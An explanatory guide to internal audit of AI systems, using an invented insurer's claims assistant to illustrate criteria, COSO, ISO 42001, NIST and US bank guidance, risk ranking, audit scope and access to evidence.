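# Internal Audit of AI Systems: Assurance Frameworks and the Records an Audit Trail Needs

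## What internal audit does, and what changes when the system is an AI

Internal auditors examine how an organisation governs itself, manages risk and controls its operations, and report their findings to the board. They may be employees or come from a firm that the organisation hires, but they work independently of the managers they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets the rules for this work in its Global Internal Audit Standards, whose current edition dates from 2024. Banks, insurers, listed companies and government departments commonly have an internal audit function, though the IIA's *Statements of Position* acknowledge that it is not compulsory everywhere.

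The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), which sets the Standards' current definitions beside those of 2017, defines assurance as a statement meant to raise confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes "when compared to established criteria". Somebody must first state what the system should do, which auditors call a criterion, and the auditor then compares what the system does with that statement. An auditor cannot give assurance that a system is good or responsible in general. Assurance can be limited or reasonable, depending on how much work the auditor has done, and neither kind is a guarantee. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct an error or harm, such as a second signature on a large payment.

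### The three lines, and the people outside them

The IIA uses its three lines model, which it revised on 8 July 2026, to explain where internal audit sits in an organisation. Mims (2026) summarises the revision in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Managers and operational staff form the first line. They own the risks of their daily work, and they design and run the controls. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal audit is the third line, which gives assurance and advice on the whole arrangement and takes no management decisions. In an insurance company, the head of claims would belong to the first line and the compliance officer to the second.

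Under the Standards, an internal audit function is independent when nothing in its position impairs its ability to do its work without bias. Objectivity is an unbiased attitude in the individual auditor. The reporting line protects both. The chief audit executive, as the Standards call the head of internal audit, answers to the board or its audit committee, so a head of claims who dislikes a finding has no power to suppress it. Advisory work strains objectivity because an auditor who helped write a policy is badly placed to judge it later. The 2026 revision calls for safeguards when a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties.

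The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a briefing for boards, quotes the Standards' requirement that the chief audit executive coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on their work. If a risk team has already tested an AI system, the auditor can use those tests after checking how the team ran them.

Outsiders also examine organisations and their AI systems, and it is easy to confuse their work with internal audit:

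- **External auditors** belong to an independent firm and give an opinion on the organisation's financial statements, mainly for shareholders and lenders. They look at an AI system when it affects the accounts.
- **Certification bodies** check an organisation against a published standard and issue a certificate that it can show to customers. A certificate for a management system covers how the organisation runs its AI work, and it can be perfectly valid while one particular system makes bad decisions.
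- **Developers** run evaluations of their own models, usually before release, to measure what a model can do and how often it misbehaves. Those tests come from the party that built the model, and they leave out the customer's instructions, documents and staff.

An internal auditor may use all three as evidence, but the board is asking the narrower question of whether this organisation's controls over this system work.

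### One ordinary audit

The procedure is easier to see in an example without AI. Suppose the criterion is a rule in an insurer's claims manual that a second employee must approve every payment above €10,000 before the money is sent.

The auditor starts with the control's design, asking whether it would prevent the error if everybody followed it. She reads the manual and looks at the payment software, which holds any payment above the limit until a different employee releases it. She finds the design sound. She can't learn from the manual whether the control actually operated, so she draws 60 payments at random from the year's 2,400 large ones and compares the time of each approval with the time of payment. Before checking them, she sets a tolerance of 5%, the error rate above which she will judge the control to have failed.

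Four of the 60 approvals (6.7%) came after the money had been paid out, all in the same fortnight in August. When the auditor asks why, a supervisor explains that she had switched off the hold to clear a backlog. The control's design was therefore weaker than it looked, because one person could disable it without anyone else noticing.

A finding, in the Standards' sense, is a gap between the criterion and the actual condition of the thing under review. Here the gap is late approval, its cause is a switch that needs no second person, and its possible effect is a large payment to the wrong claimant. The conclusion is the auditor's professional judgment on all the findings together, and according to the IIA it should indicate satisfactory or unsatisfactory performance. This one is unsatisfactory. (What anyone can infer about 2,400 payments from 60 is a matter of statistics, and it gets harder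 with AI.)

The auditor in this example could draw on four kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the supervisor how approvals work | People misremember, or describe the manual |
| Observation | Sits beside a claims handler and watches | Covers only that hour, and people take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Reads the manual and the payment records | Only as reliable as the records |
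| Reperformance | Works out from the claim file what was payable and compares the result with the approved sum | Needs the original inputs and a procedure that gives the same answer twice |

Auditors rarely base a conclusion on inquiry alone. In the August case, the supervisor's explanation was useful because the payment records already pointed to the fortnight.

### The claims assistant

Now suppose the same insurer installs a claims assistant that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. The insurer rents access to the model from a vendor, so the vendor is the model's provider and the insurer is its deployer.

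When a claim comes in, the insurer's software searches the company's policy documents for passages that seem relevant, such as the clause on water damage. It sends the model the claim, those passages and a system prompt, which contains the insurer's standing instructions for every case. The model returns a recommendation to pay or refuse, with a short explanation. A human reviewer reads both and decides.

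This happens 40,000 times a month, or about 1,900 times each working day. Even if only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, the reviewers would have to catch 400 errors every month.

The reviewer is the main control, and the auditor can ask the same two questions about it as about the second signature. The design question is whether the reviewer sees the claim file or just the model's summary of it, since a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot notice what the model left out. The operation question is whether the reviewer actually reviews each claim. The records may show that a reviewer clicked "approve" on every claim, but this is weak evidence of a review if most clicks came four seconds after the file opened. A better test would be to give experienced handlers a sample of closed claims without the model's recommendation and see how often they reach a different decision.

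Much of the rest is ordinary audit work, much like checking the payments. An auditor can check who may edit the system prompt, who approved the last edit, and whether reviewers had any training. The difficulties come from four properties of the model and its supply, each of which weakens a particular step of the procedure. Other groupings are possible, and COSO, the committee behind a widely used framework for internal control, has its own list of generative AI's characteristics.

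**Outputs vary.** The model can recommend paying a claim in the morning and refusing an identical one in the afternoon, partly because such systems commonly choose their words with some randomness. Reperformance assumes that a sound procedure gives the same answer twice. With an AI system, a different answer on the second run doesn't prove that anything went wrong on the first, so the auditor has to estimate how often the system errs over many cases and repeated runs.

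**Behaviour changes with updates.** The vendor may replace the model in March, and the insurer's staff may reword the system prompt in May. Sixty recommendations sampled from across the year might then come from three different systems, and a satisfactory result for the January system would be weak evidence about the system running in June.

**Reasons are opaque.** An auditor can read the rule that holds a payment above €10,000, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Asking the model why it recommended refusal does not solve this, because the answer is more generated text and may not match what produced the recommendation.

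**Part of the system belongs to a vendor.** The insurer's auditor can open the prompt, the policy documents and the reviewers' screens, but she can inspect the vendor's training data, test results and change records only if the contract gives her that right. The vendor's staff also do not answer to the insurer's board.

The properties also make one another worse. If the system gives a different recommendation for an old claim today, the cause could be chance or an unannounced change by the vendor, and the auditor cannot look inside the model to find out which. She can fall back on the record of what the system received and returned at the time, if somebody kept it.

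### How far auditors have got

Surveys of internal auditors cover two activities that are often confused in headlines: auditing the AI systems that an organisation uses, and using AI to do audit work. Many surveys report high use. In August 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) published a webinar poll of 743 audit professionals in which 93% reported some use of AI. People who attend a webinar about audit technology are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the true share may be lower. The use is also fairly limited. *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026) gives the breakdown: 60% use AI to prepare for audits, 60% use it to draft issues or reports, and 30% use it in audit testing. Only 15% say their department routinely runs formal use cases.

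These numbers describe auditors' tools. A department could be among the 93% and never have examined an AI system in its life.

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans, the highest figure for the auditing of AI. This figure doesn't show how much auditing takes place, because a plan only states what a function intends to do, and an "AI assessment" could be anything from reading the company's AI policy to testing thousands of outputs.

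Confidence is much lower. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* reports a 2025 survey of 213 internal audit leaders in North America and Europe, of whom 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro sells software to audit departments and has an interest in their feeling unprepared, and the survey is older than Loupe's article, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be misleading. The two figures are still consistent if many teams have planned an AI audit without being sure how to carry it out.

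The European survey behind the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027* shows a similar pattern. Respondents rate digital disruption and AI as a highly important and severe risk, but they place it near the bottom for maturity of risk management and relatively low for audit effort and coverage. Audit effort does seem to be growing. *Internal audit shifts toward high-risk areas like AI* (Cohn, 2026) describes auditors focusing increasingly on digital disruption, and on AI most of all.

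AI audits have to compete with other audits for time. The IIA's research foundation surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in North America between October and December 2025. *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less*, which presents the results, reports that cybersecurity and IT together take roughly 20% of audit effort in most sectors. If AI audits come out of that 20%, they share it with audits of passwords, backups and every other system the organisation runs.

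Some of auditors' work on AI is advice, which the Standards distinguish from assurance. In February 2026 the IIA released a survey of more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America, which its foundation had run with the software company AuditBoard. Of those surveyed, 51% said they advise management on AI-related governance or policy updates. Such advice may well be useful, but it gives the board no evidence that a control operated, and it may disqualify the auditors who gave it from auditing the same policy later.

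The gap between design and operation also exists for AI. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations using AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works, and that internal audit often finds errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. In Optro's survey, 63% of organisations had not yet defined a formal risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk they are willing to accept) or a governance framework for AI. An auditor in such an organisation has no in-house criterion to compare the system with and must find one elsewhere before testing can begin.

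## Choosing the criteria to audit against

Under the IIA's Standards, an auditor first checks whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria for the activity. If so, she must use them; otherwise, she works out suitable criteria in discussion with the board and senior management. Quite a few published AI frameworks can help with that discussion, but none is ready to test against as it stands, because each leaves out numbers, names and deadlines that only the organisation can supply.

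### What makes a criterion usable

Nobody could test the statement that the invented insurer's claims assistant should be accurate and under proper human oversight, though everyone at the insurer would accept it. Two auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether the oversight was "proper", and the head of claims would side with the more lenient auditor.

A usable criterion is specific, which means it names the system, the person who must act and the action or result. It is also testable, which means evidence exists and two competent auditors would interpret the criterion the same way. The managers under audit accept it as a fair statement of what they should do. The insurer's rule about a second approval for large payments met all these conditions.

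An auditor could make "proper human oversight" testable by requiring the reviewer to open the claimant's original documents and write down her reason before refusing a claim. The software can show whether she opened the documents, but not whether she read them. Criteria made specific enough to check against computer records often have this weakness. The auditor should therefore write the purpose beside the test (here, that a person has checked the refusal against the evidence) and look for ways staff could pass the test without fulfilling its purpose.

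Managers should accept the criterion before anyone sees results, since otherwise a dispute about the finding turns into a dispute about the criterion. They do not have a veto, however. If the head of claims rejects any limit on wrongful refusals, the auditor can take the disagreement to the audit committee. Managers' ownership of the criterion also protects the auditor's objectivity, since she will later judge the control against it.

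The criteria also have to be complete as a set. An insurer's managers will readily propose a limit on wrongful payments, because the insurer loses money on them. They may leave out a limit on wrongful refusals, which cost claimants money, because claimants have no part in choosing the criteria.

### Internal control over generative AI

For a system built on a language model, the most complete starting point is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026. COSO is a joint initiative of five accounting, finance and audit associations, including the IIA. Its 2013 general framework for internal control has five components and 17 principles. Lamb (2026) points out in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* that the new publication keeps the five components and proposes no new governance structure. A finance director who has worked with the components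 for years is therefore unlikely to object to them as unfair.

| Component | What COSO expects where generative AI is in use | What the insurer's auditor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | A named owner for each tool, a policy on acceptable use, training to suit each role, and a board with sight of AI use and its risks | Whether the owner could actually stop the claims assistant, and who decides when she is away |
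| Risk assessment | Clear objectives and success criteria for each use, and a fresh assessment before a significant change affects operations | Which changes are significant: a new model surely, one reworded sentence in the system prompt perhaps |
| Control activities | Human checking in proportion to the risk, and a separation between configuring the system and approving its outputs | How thoroughly a reviewer must check a €200 claim and a €20,000 one |
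| Information and communication | Enough information to understand and validate an output, and notice of incidents, changes and limitations | Who must hear about a new prompt, and how soon |
| Monitoring activities | Continuous measurement, separate periodic evaluations, and analysis of what caused each deficiency | The error rates that trigger an investigation or a return to manual work |

Most of the auditor's effort goes into the right-hand column. Before considering any control, COSO also asks whether generative AI is the right tool. A written rule might handle a simple claim with a fixed payout and give the same answer every time.

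The guidance sorts uses of AI by what the system does, because product names change too quickly. It lists eight capability types: extracting data from documents, transforming and combining data, processing transactions automatically, orchestrating workflows, producing judgments and forecasts, monitoring for anomalies, retrieving and summarising knowledge, and working with people through a chat interface. An appendix gives each type a profile with typical risks, controls under all five components, sample metrics and the documents an auditor might expect to find.

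The claims assistant covers at least three of these types, since it extracts facts from the claim, retrieves passages from the policy documents and produces a judgment. An auditor should classify the system by what happens in practice, even if the project documents describe it differently. COSO gives the automatic processing of insurance claims as an example of transaction processing. The assistant only recommends and a person decides, but if reviewers approve every recommendation within four seconds, the assistant is in effect processing transactions. The controls for that type then become relevant, such as sending doubtful cases to a review queue with enough context, attaching a reason to every override and periodically redoing some of the work by hand.

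The guidance's labels for the types are slightly inconsistent. The main list includes knowledge retrieval, but one of the case studies has "regulatory and policy intelligence" in its place, and Lamb uses similar wording. The appendix prints the knowledge retrieval heading twice, the second time above what is plainly the profile for human–AI collaboration. An audit report that cites a type should also define it.

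### Outputs as assertions, and when management relies on them

COSO bases its advice on five characteristics of generative AI: its outputs vary, it changes often, it spreads errors as easily as efficiency, almost anyone can start using it, and it can help to check other AI. Because outputs vary and can be wrong even when stated confidently, controls should treat them as "claims requiring validation".

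At the invented insurer, a recommendation to refuse a burst-pipe claim is then a statement that still needs support, and the auditor asks what support the reviewer had. The policy clause and the plumber's report would count, but the model's own explanation would not. Among other methods, COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. This takes little effort and can catch simple errors, but two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

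How much evidence an organisation needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. COSO defines reliance specifically for internal control over financial reporting, the controls meant to keep a company's published accounts free of material error. Management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's outputs as part of the evidence that such a control is well designed or works.

The guidance illustrates this with journal entries, the bookkeeping records that make up the accounts. In the reliance example, an AI system matches entries to their supporting documents, and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In the non-reliance example, the AI suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items, then documents the review and approval. If management relies on the AI, the AI control has to meet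 the ordinary evidence standards for financial reporting. The company documents the prompt, configuration and model version, explains how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keeps enough evidence to support the control. Without reliance, the company may need proportionately less documentation and evidence.

The distinction between relying on a system's output and not relying on it is probably the most useful one in the publication, and an auditor can also use it outside financial reporting. A reviewer relies on the claims assistant's summary if it is all she sees, but not if she works through the claim file and reaches her own decision.

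The words "or a sample" weaken this distinction, though. If an accountant redoes 5% of the matches, the company still relies on the AI for the other 95%, yet the example counts as non-reliance and is held to a lighter standard of evidence. An auditor should ask how large the sample was, how the accountant chose it and what she did when she found a mismatch. The classification can also change without anyone deciding that it should, as when a procedure requires independent review but reviewers, pressed for time, gradually stop opening the files.

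### What the other frameworks supply

The IIA has an AI Auditing Framework with three domains (governance, management and internal audit) that follow the three lines model. According to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), the institute recently added support tools, including questionnaires for management, the enterprise risk team, the audit committee and the board. These help an auditor who doesn't know what to ask, but a completed questionnaire is only inquiry. If a manager answers that the insurer monitors the claims assistant's accuracy, the auditor still needs to see the monitoring reports. The questionnaire also cannot supply the level of accuracy that the insurer should demand. The same centre's prompts for auditors, from August 2026, help auditors use AI in their own work rather than audit AI systems.

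ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Its annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The standard's language is firmer than COSO's, and certification bodies can certify organisations against it. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether it works effectively. For each audit, the organisation must define the objectives, criteria and scope, and select objective and impartial auditors.

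"Internal audit" has a looser meaning there than in the IIA's Standards. A trained colleague from another department can carry out a clause 9.2 audit without reporting to the board, so a board member who hears that "internal audit has covered AI" should ask which kind was done. ISO 19011, which has a new 2026 edition, gives guidance on conducting such audits, from planning a programme to judging auditors' competence. It applies equally to quality or environmental management, so auditors must get criteria for AI from another source.

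The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, groups its advice under four functions: governing an organisation's AI work, mapping the context and risks of each system, measuring those risks and managing them. Each function is divided into outcomes. One outcome is that the organisation has demonstrated that the system is valid and reliable. This is a good heading for an audit criterion, but NIST deliberately leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so the insurer must decide how many wrong recommendations are too many.

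Financial firms have a more detailed version of NIST's work. A partnership of financial executives, regulators and others adapted it into a questionnaire on the firm's stage of AI adoption, a matrix of risks and controls, a user guidebook and a reference guide (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Mushahwar and Rippe, 2026) gives the number of control objectives as 230. That is far more than one audit could test properly, so the auditor has to choose which ones to use as criteria.

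ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, has revised its IT Audit Framework (ITAF) for the first time since 2020. The fifth edition extends beyond traditional IT controls to AI governance and continuous assurance, adds guidance on auditing machine learning, and comes with an updated guideline on choosing and evaluating samples. ITAF mainly sets requirements for the auditor. It helps a board judge whether the auditor planned, sampled and reported competently, but is much less useful for judging whether an insurer may let a language model recommend refusals.

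The research behind audits of this kind goes back at least to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), in which Raji, Smart and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed a procedure called SMACTR. The name comes from its stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet.
2. **Mapping:** they work out who built which part and interview the people involved.
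3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and the model's intended uses, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which can mean abandoning the product.

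The criteria in SMACTR are the company's own published AI principles, and the auditors must decide how to turn a principle such as fairness into a pass mark. The procedure also centres on development before launch. A SMACTR audit could therefore stop a bad system from reaching customers, but it couldn't show that a reviewer did her job every day for a year.

### The gap in US bank supervision

Bank auditors used to have more guidance to audit against. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing model risk, widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It became the standard reference for how a bank should develop, validate and monitor a model.

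On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the statistical credit score a bank gives an applicant. It excludes generative and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools) as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover a language model that reads the same applicant's documents and recommends refusal.

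The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and expects the text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Excluded systems still need controls. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary, quotes the footnote's next sentence, under which the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls over any excluded system. The auditor's first criterion for a bank's chatbot is therefore the bank's own policy, if it has one that covers chatbots.

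The consultancy iason also concludes from the guidance that internal audit should evaluate how well the bank's arrangements for model risk work, without duplicating the validation. That division of labour depends on somebody having validated the model. An excluded system may not have been validated, so the auditor should check this first.

In April the agencies also promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026. Regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks,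 published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). (Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI that exceeds human ability.) The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance leaves out. Its sixteen components include testing, documentation and auditability, and internal audit (OCC, 2026).

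An auditor can't audit a bank directly against the OCC's supervisory framework for super intelligence. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the document creates no expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document what a system is for and "may" assess each use before deployment, so a bank that does neither has not breached the framework. The law firm nevertheless thinks the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. A sensible auditor would read it for that purpose and suggest that the bank adopt the parts it agrees with as policy. Once the board has adopted them, she can audit against them.

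### From a general expectation to three tests

It is easier to write criteria by starting from a single expectation. COSO expects organisations to treat prompts, system prompts, retrieval connectors (the links through which a system fetches documents) and transformation rules as "governed configurations", with a version history, approval workflows and plans for rollback (returning to an earlier version). A manager may not be able to tell from this whether she complies, so the auditor might propose the following criteria for the invented claims assistant.

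| Criterion | Evidence | The control fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approves each change to the system prompt, search settings or policy documents before it goes live | The complete list of the year's changes from the software that puts them live, with authors, approvers and times | Even one change lacks an earlier approval by a second person |
| For any recommendation, staff can retrieve the exact prompt, settings and policy passages behind it, and the model version | A random sample of 60 recommendations from the year | Staff cannot do so for more than three of the 60 |
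| Staff can restore the last approved configuration within four hours of deciding to do so | A rehearsal on a test copy, with the auditor watching | Restoration takes longer, or the restored version differs from the approved one |

The first criterion has no tolerance, although the payment audit allowed 5%. A bad prompt affects every claim until somebody notices, whereas a late payment approval affected only one payment. Prompt changes are also few enough in a year for the auditor to check them all. She takes the list of changes from the software that puts them live because a folder of approval forms would omit any change that nobody approved.

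Suppose the head of claims says that four hours is unrealistic at weekends, and offers to keep that deadline within working hours and switch to fully manual review until Monday. The auditor can accept that, because it still protects claimants. He might also ask to exempt minor wording changes to the prompt. She should refuse, because even changing "may refuse" to "should refuse" could alter thousands of decisions.

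The third criterion covers only what the insurer controls. If the vendor withdraws an old model version, the insurer cannot restore it, so the criterion should state what staff do then. One of COSO's case studies shows another limit. A legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and when a vendor's update made the AI worse at reading scanned text, the team reversed the update within 24 hours. But the team discovered the problem through quarterly monitoring, so the faulty version might already have been running for weeks. An organization that sets a deadline for rollback should therefore also set one for detecting faults.

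### Paperwork and performance

The insurer could meet all three criteria with a configuration that is approved, retrievable and reversible, and still refuse one valid claim in twenty because the configuration gives bad recommendations.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control, which leave tidy records, and lose touch with the work those systems are supposed to improve. Organisations then learn to produce the records. AI frameworks can encourage the same behaviour, because it's much easier to write a policy, appoint an owner and hold a training session than to find out how often a language model is wrong.

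COSO anticipates the complaint. It asks for documentation in proportion to a system's significance, enough to show what the organisation evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, and describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". This reply has some merit, because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which version of the prompt produced it. COSO also calls for performance tests before and after deployment, and its sample metrics include the accuracy of extracted data and the rate of fabricated content.

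Other metrics on the same lists support the critics' view, however. The percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off can reach 100% even if nobody opens a claim file. Neither this percentage nor the completion rate for training measures whether the decisions were right. Because both are the easiest figures to collect, they are likely to fill the first dashboard that management shows the auditor.

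The objection is right about how organisations can use these frameworks, but that isn't a reason for the auditor to ignore them. She can add a criterion about results to those about procedure. For the claims assistant, this criterion might be that experienced handlers, deciding a sample of closed claims blind, find no more than 2% of refusals wrong. The board has to approve the 2% because no framework specifies it, and the handlers' time makes this by far the most expensive of the four criteria to test.

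## Deciding which systems to audit and obtaining access

The auditor at the hypothetical insurer now has criteria for the claims assistant, but she doesn't yet know whether it is the system that most needs an audit. To find out, she builds an inventory of the insurer's AI systems, searches for any that nobody registered, and ranks them all by risk. She then sets the scope of the audit, gets agreement on what she may see, and finds people who can do the work.

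### Building the inventory

The inventory needs a row for each use of AI, because one product can have several uses. The same language model might recommend refusals in the claims department and write birthday greetings in marketing, and a single row would hide the more dangerous use. Each row gives the purpose, the people errors could hurt, the number of cases a month, the vendor and model, whether the system acts without a person's approval, and the named owner COSO expects every tool to have. If no manager will accept that role, the lack of an owner is an audit finding even before any testing.

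Managers supply the first version, and they will miss some systems, perhaps because they don't think of a feature in their accounting software as AI. COSO also warns about "shadow AI", which staff set up without authorisation or outside the IT department's oversight. The auditor can look for it in three sets of data:

- Invoices, card statements and expense claims show payments to AI vendors. They omit free tools, and AI features that a supplier adds to software the insurer already pays for.
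- Network records show which outside services the insurer's computers contact, though not why. They omit private phones.
- Single sign-on lets staff open many applications with one company login, and the login system records each application they open. It has no record of accounts that staff created with a private email address.

Suppose the insurer's network records show 35 laptops in the claims department contacting a free chatbot every day. Handlers explain that they paste medical reports into it to get summaries. Spending and sign-on data would not have revealed this. If the insurer punishes the handlers, their colleagues will hide their own use, so letting staff register tools without penalty for a month would probably uncover more. Because network records contain personal data about employees, the auditor should consult the data protection officer before searching them, and search only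 for the addresses of AI vendors.

### Ranking the systems

Suppose the completed inventory includes the three invented systems below. The auditor scores each system from 1 to 5 on possible harm, autonomy (how much it does without human approval) and volume, then multiplies the three scores, as is done in many risk registers.

| Invented system | Harm | Autonomy | Volume | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
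| Email sorter, which forwards 200,000 customer emails a month to departments | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Claims assistant, which recommends payment or refusal on 40,000 claims a month | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Cancellation agent, which cancels 30 policies a month for suspected fraud without asking anyone | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |

The email sorter comes first and the cancellation agent last, although the sorter's typical error delays a reply by a day, while a wrongly cancelled policy could leave a family uninsured in a house fire.

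Multiplying the scores is misleading because they show only rank order. The sorter handles more than 6,000 times as many cases as the cancellation agent, but its volume score is only five times as high. A wrongful cancellation might cost thousands of times as much as a misdirected email, but its harm score is only two and a half times as high.

The result also depends heavily on scores that people can dispute. The claims assistant gets 2 for autonomy because a human reviewer decides. If reviewers approve its recommendations within four seconds, a score of 4 would be fairer, which would double the product to 64 and rank the assistant first. The auditor would need to know how long reviewers take before deciding whether to audit the assistant, but she would only learn this from the audit.

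A single number also doesn't show what kind of risk it describes. The sample risk register in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates a catastrophic cyberattack, the theft of a model and help with building weapons all at 15. If a rating like this is likelihood times impact, each on a five-point scale, 15 could mean a moderately likely catastrophe or a very likely moderate loss, which a board would want to treat differently.

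Keeping the scores separate and having the board approve a few rules in advance works better. One rule might be that any system able to cause severe harm without human approval gets an audit this year, whatever its volume, which would put the cancellation agent at the top of the list.

For the other two systems, the auditor can make rough estimates in euros. If 1% of the claims assistant's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of them, 100 wrong decisions a month get through. At €1,500 each, they cost €150,000. If the sorter misdirects 3% of emails at a cost of €1 each, the total is €6,000. Even if either estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the claims assistant's errors would still cost more.

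Gomez and colleagues follow the usual advice to concentrate on residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied. But a control that appears strong in the documentation reduces the estimated residual risk and lowers the system's audit priority, so nobody tests the control. The auditor should therefore also estimate the harm without the control, to see how much depends on it. Without reviewers, for example, the claims assistant's 400 monthly errors would cost €600,000.

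### Fixing the scope

Suppose the insurer has enough auditors to examine both the cancellation agent and the claims assistant this year. An audit of the claims assistant could still mean an audit of the model, of the system around it, or of its governance. Gomez and colleagues draw this distinction for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but it is useful to a deployer too.

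| Level | What the auditor examines | How fast assurance goes stale | Cost | Delay to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the model's behaviour and hidden abilities meet safety objectives | Fast, as models change and people find new ways around safeguards | High: scarce specialists, secure access and repeated tests | High: a test can hold up a release |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium: IT auditors already have most of the skills | Medium |
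| Governance | Who decides, who can stop a release and what the board hears | Slowly | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Low |
| All three | How the levels fit together | Slowly, since controls at one level can reveal or offset a failure at another | High, though the audits can share evidence | Medium, if the auditor spaces them out |

The authors based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement. The rating for the combined audit seems generous, because a test of March's model is poor evidence about June's model, and governance interviews don't change that. The other levels can help the auditor notice that the test is out of date, though.

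Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid for a long time, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them. A system audit can establish that monitoring would catch a harmful output without showing how often the model produces one.

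The insurer's auditor can't open the vendor's model, but she can test its recommendations on the insurer's own claims. She should probably spend most of her time on the system, which includes the document search, the prompt and the reviewers. She can also add a blind test of refusals and a short review of who has the power to switch the assistant off.

An auditor can decide what belongs in the scope by tracing one harm from beginning to end. For example, an insurer might refuse a valid burst-pipe claim because the search returns the wrong policy clause, the model recommends refusal, the reviewer agrees and the complaints team does not correct the mistake. Each of those points should have a control that the audit could test. The scope should also state the period it covers and what it excludes. If the auditor leaves out complaints, the board needs to know that before it reads a satisfactory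 conclusion.

How often to repeat the audit is a separate decision from how often to update the audit plan. The IIA's Standards require a risk assessment at least once a year, and Gomez and colleagues recommend that frontier developers also update the plan during the year. That costs little, since it mainly takes the chief audit executive's time. For the audits themselves they discuss four options:

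- **Annual cycles** are normal for high-risk areas. Lower-risk areas may wait two or three years.
- **Half-yearly or quarterly cycles** suit the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident, but they take a lot of staff time.
- **Unscheduled reviews** can deal with an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, but usually give only limited assurance.
- **Continuous auditing** uses automated tests and finds problems soonest. It needs specialist skills and expensive monitoring, and somebody has to audit the automated tests.

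The insurer might audit the claims assistant annually, run an automated check each month that every prompt change has an approval, and order an unscheduled review when the vendor replaces the model.

### Agreeing access inside the organisation

Internal auditors are supposed to have access to all the information their work requires. The auditor should still agree on the details of that access in writing before she starts, or she may spend the first weeks of the audit waiting for a login.

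Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is responsible. Procedural information shows how controls should work, and operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical information includes logs, test results and, at a developer, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). An auditor with only the first two kinds can judge a control's design but not whether it operates.

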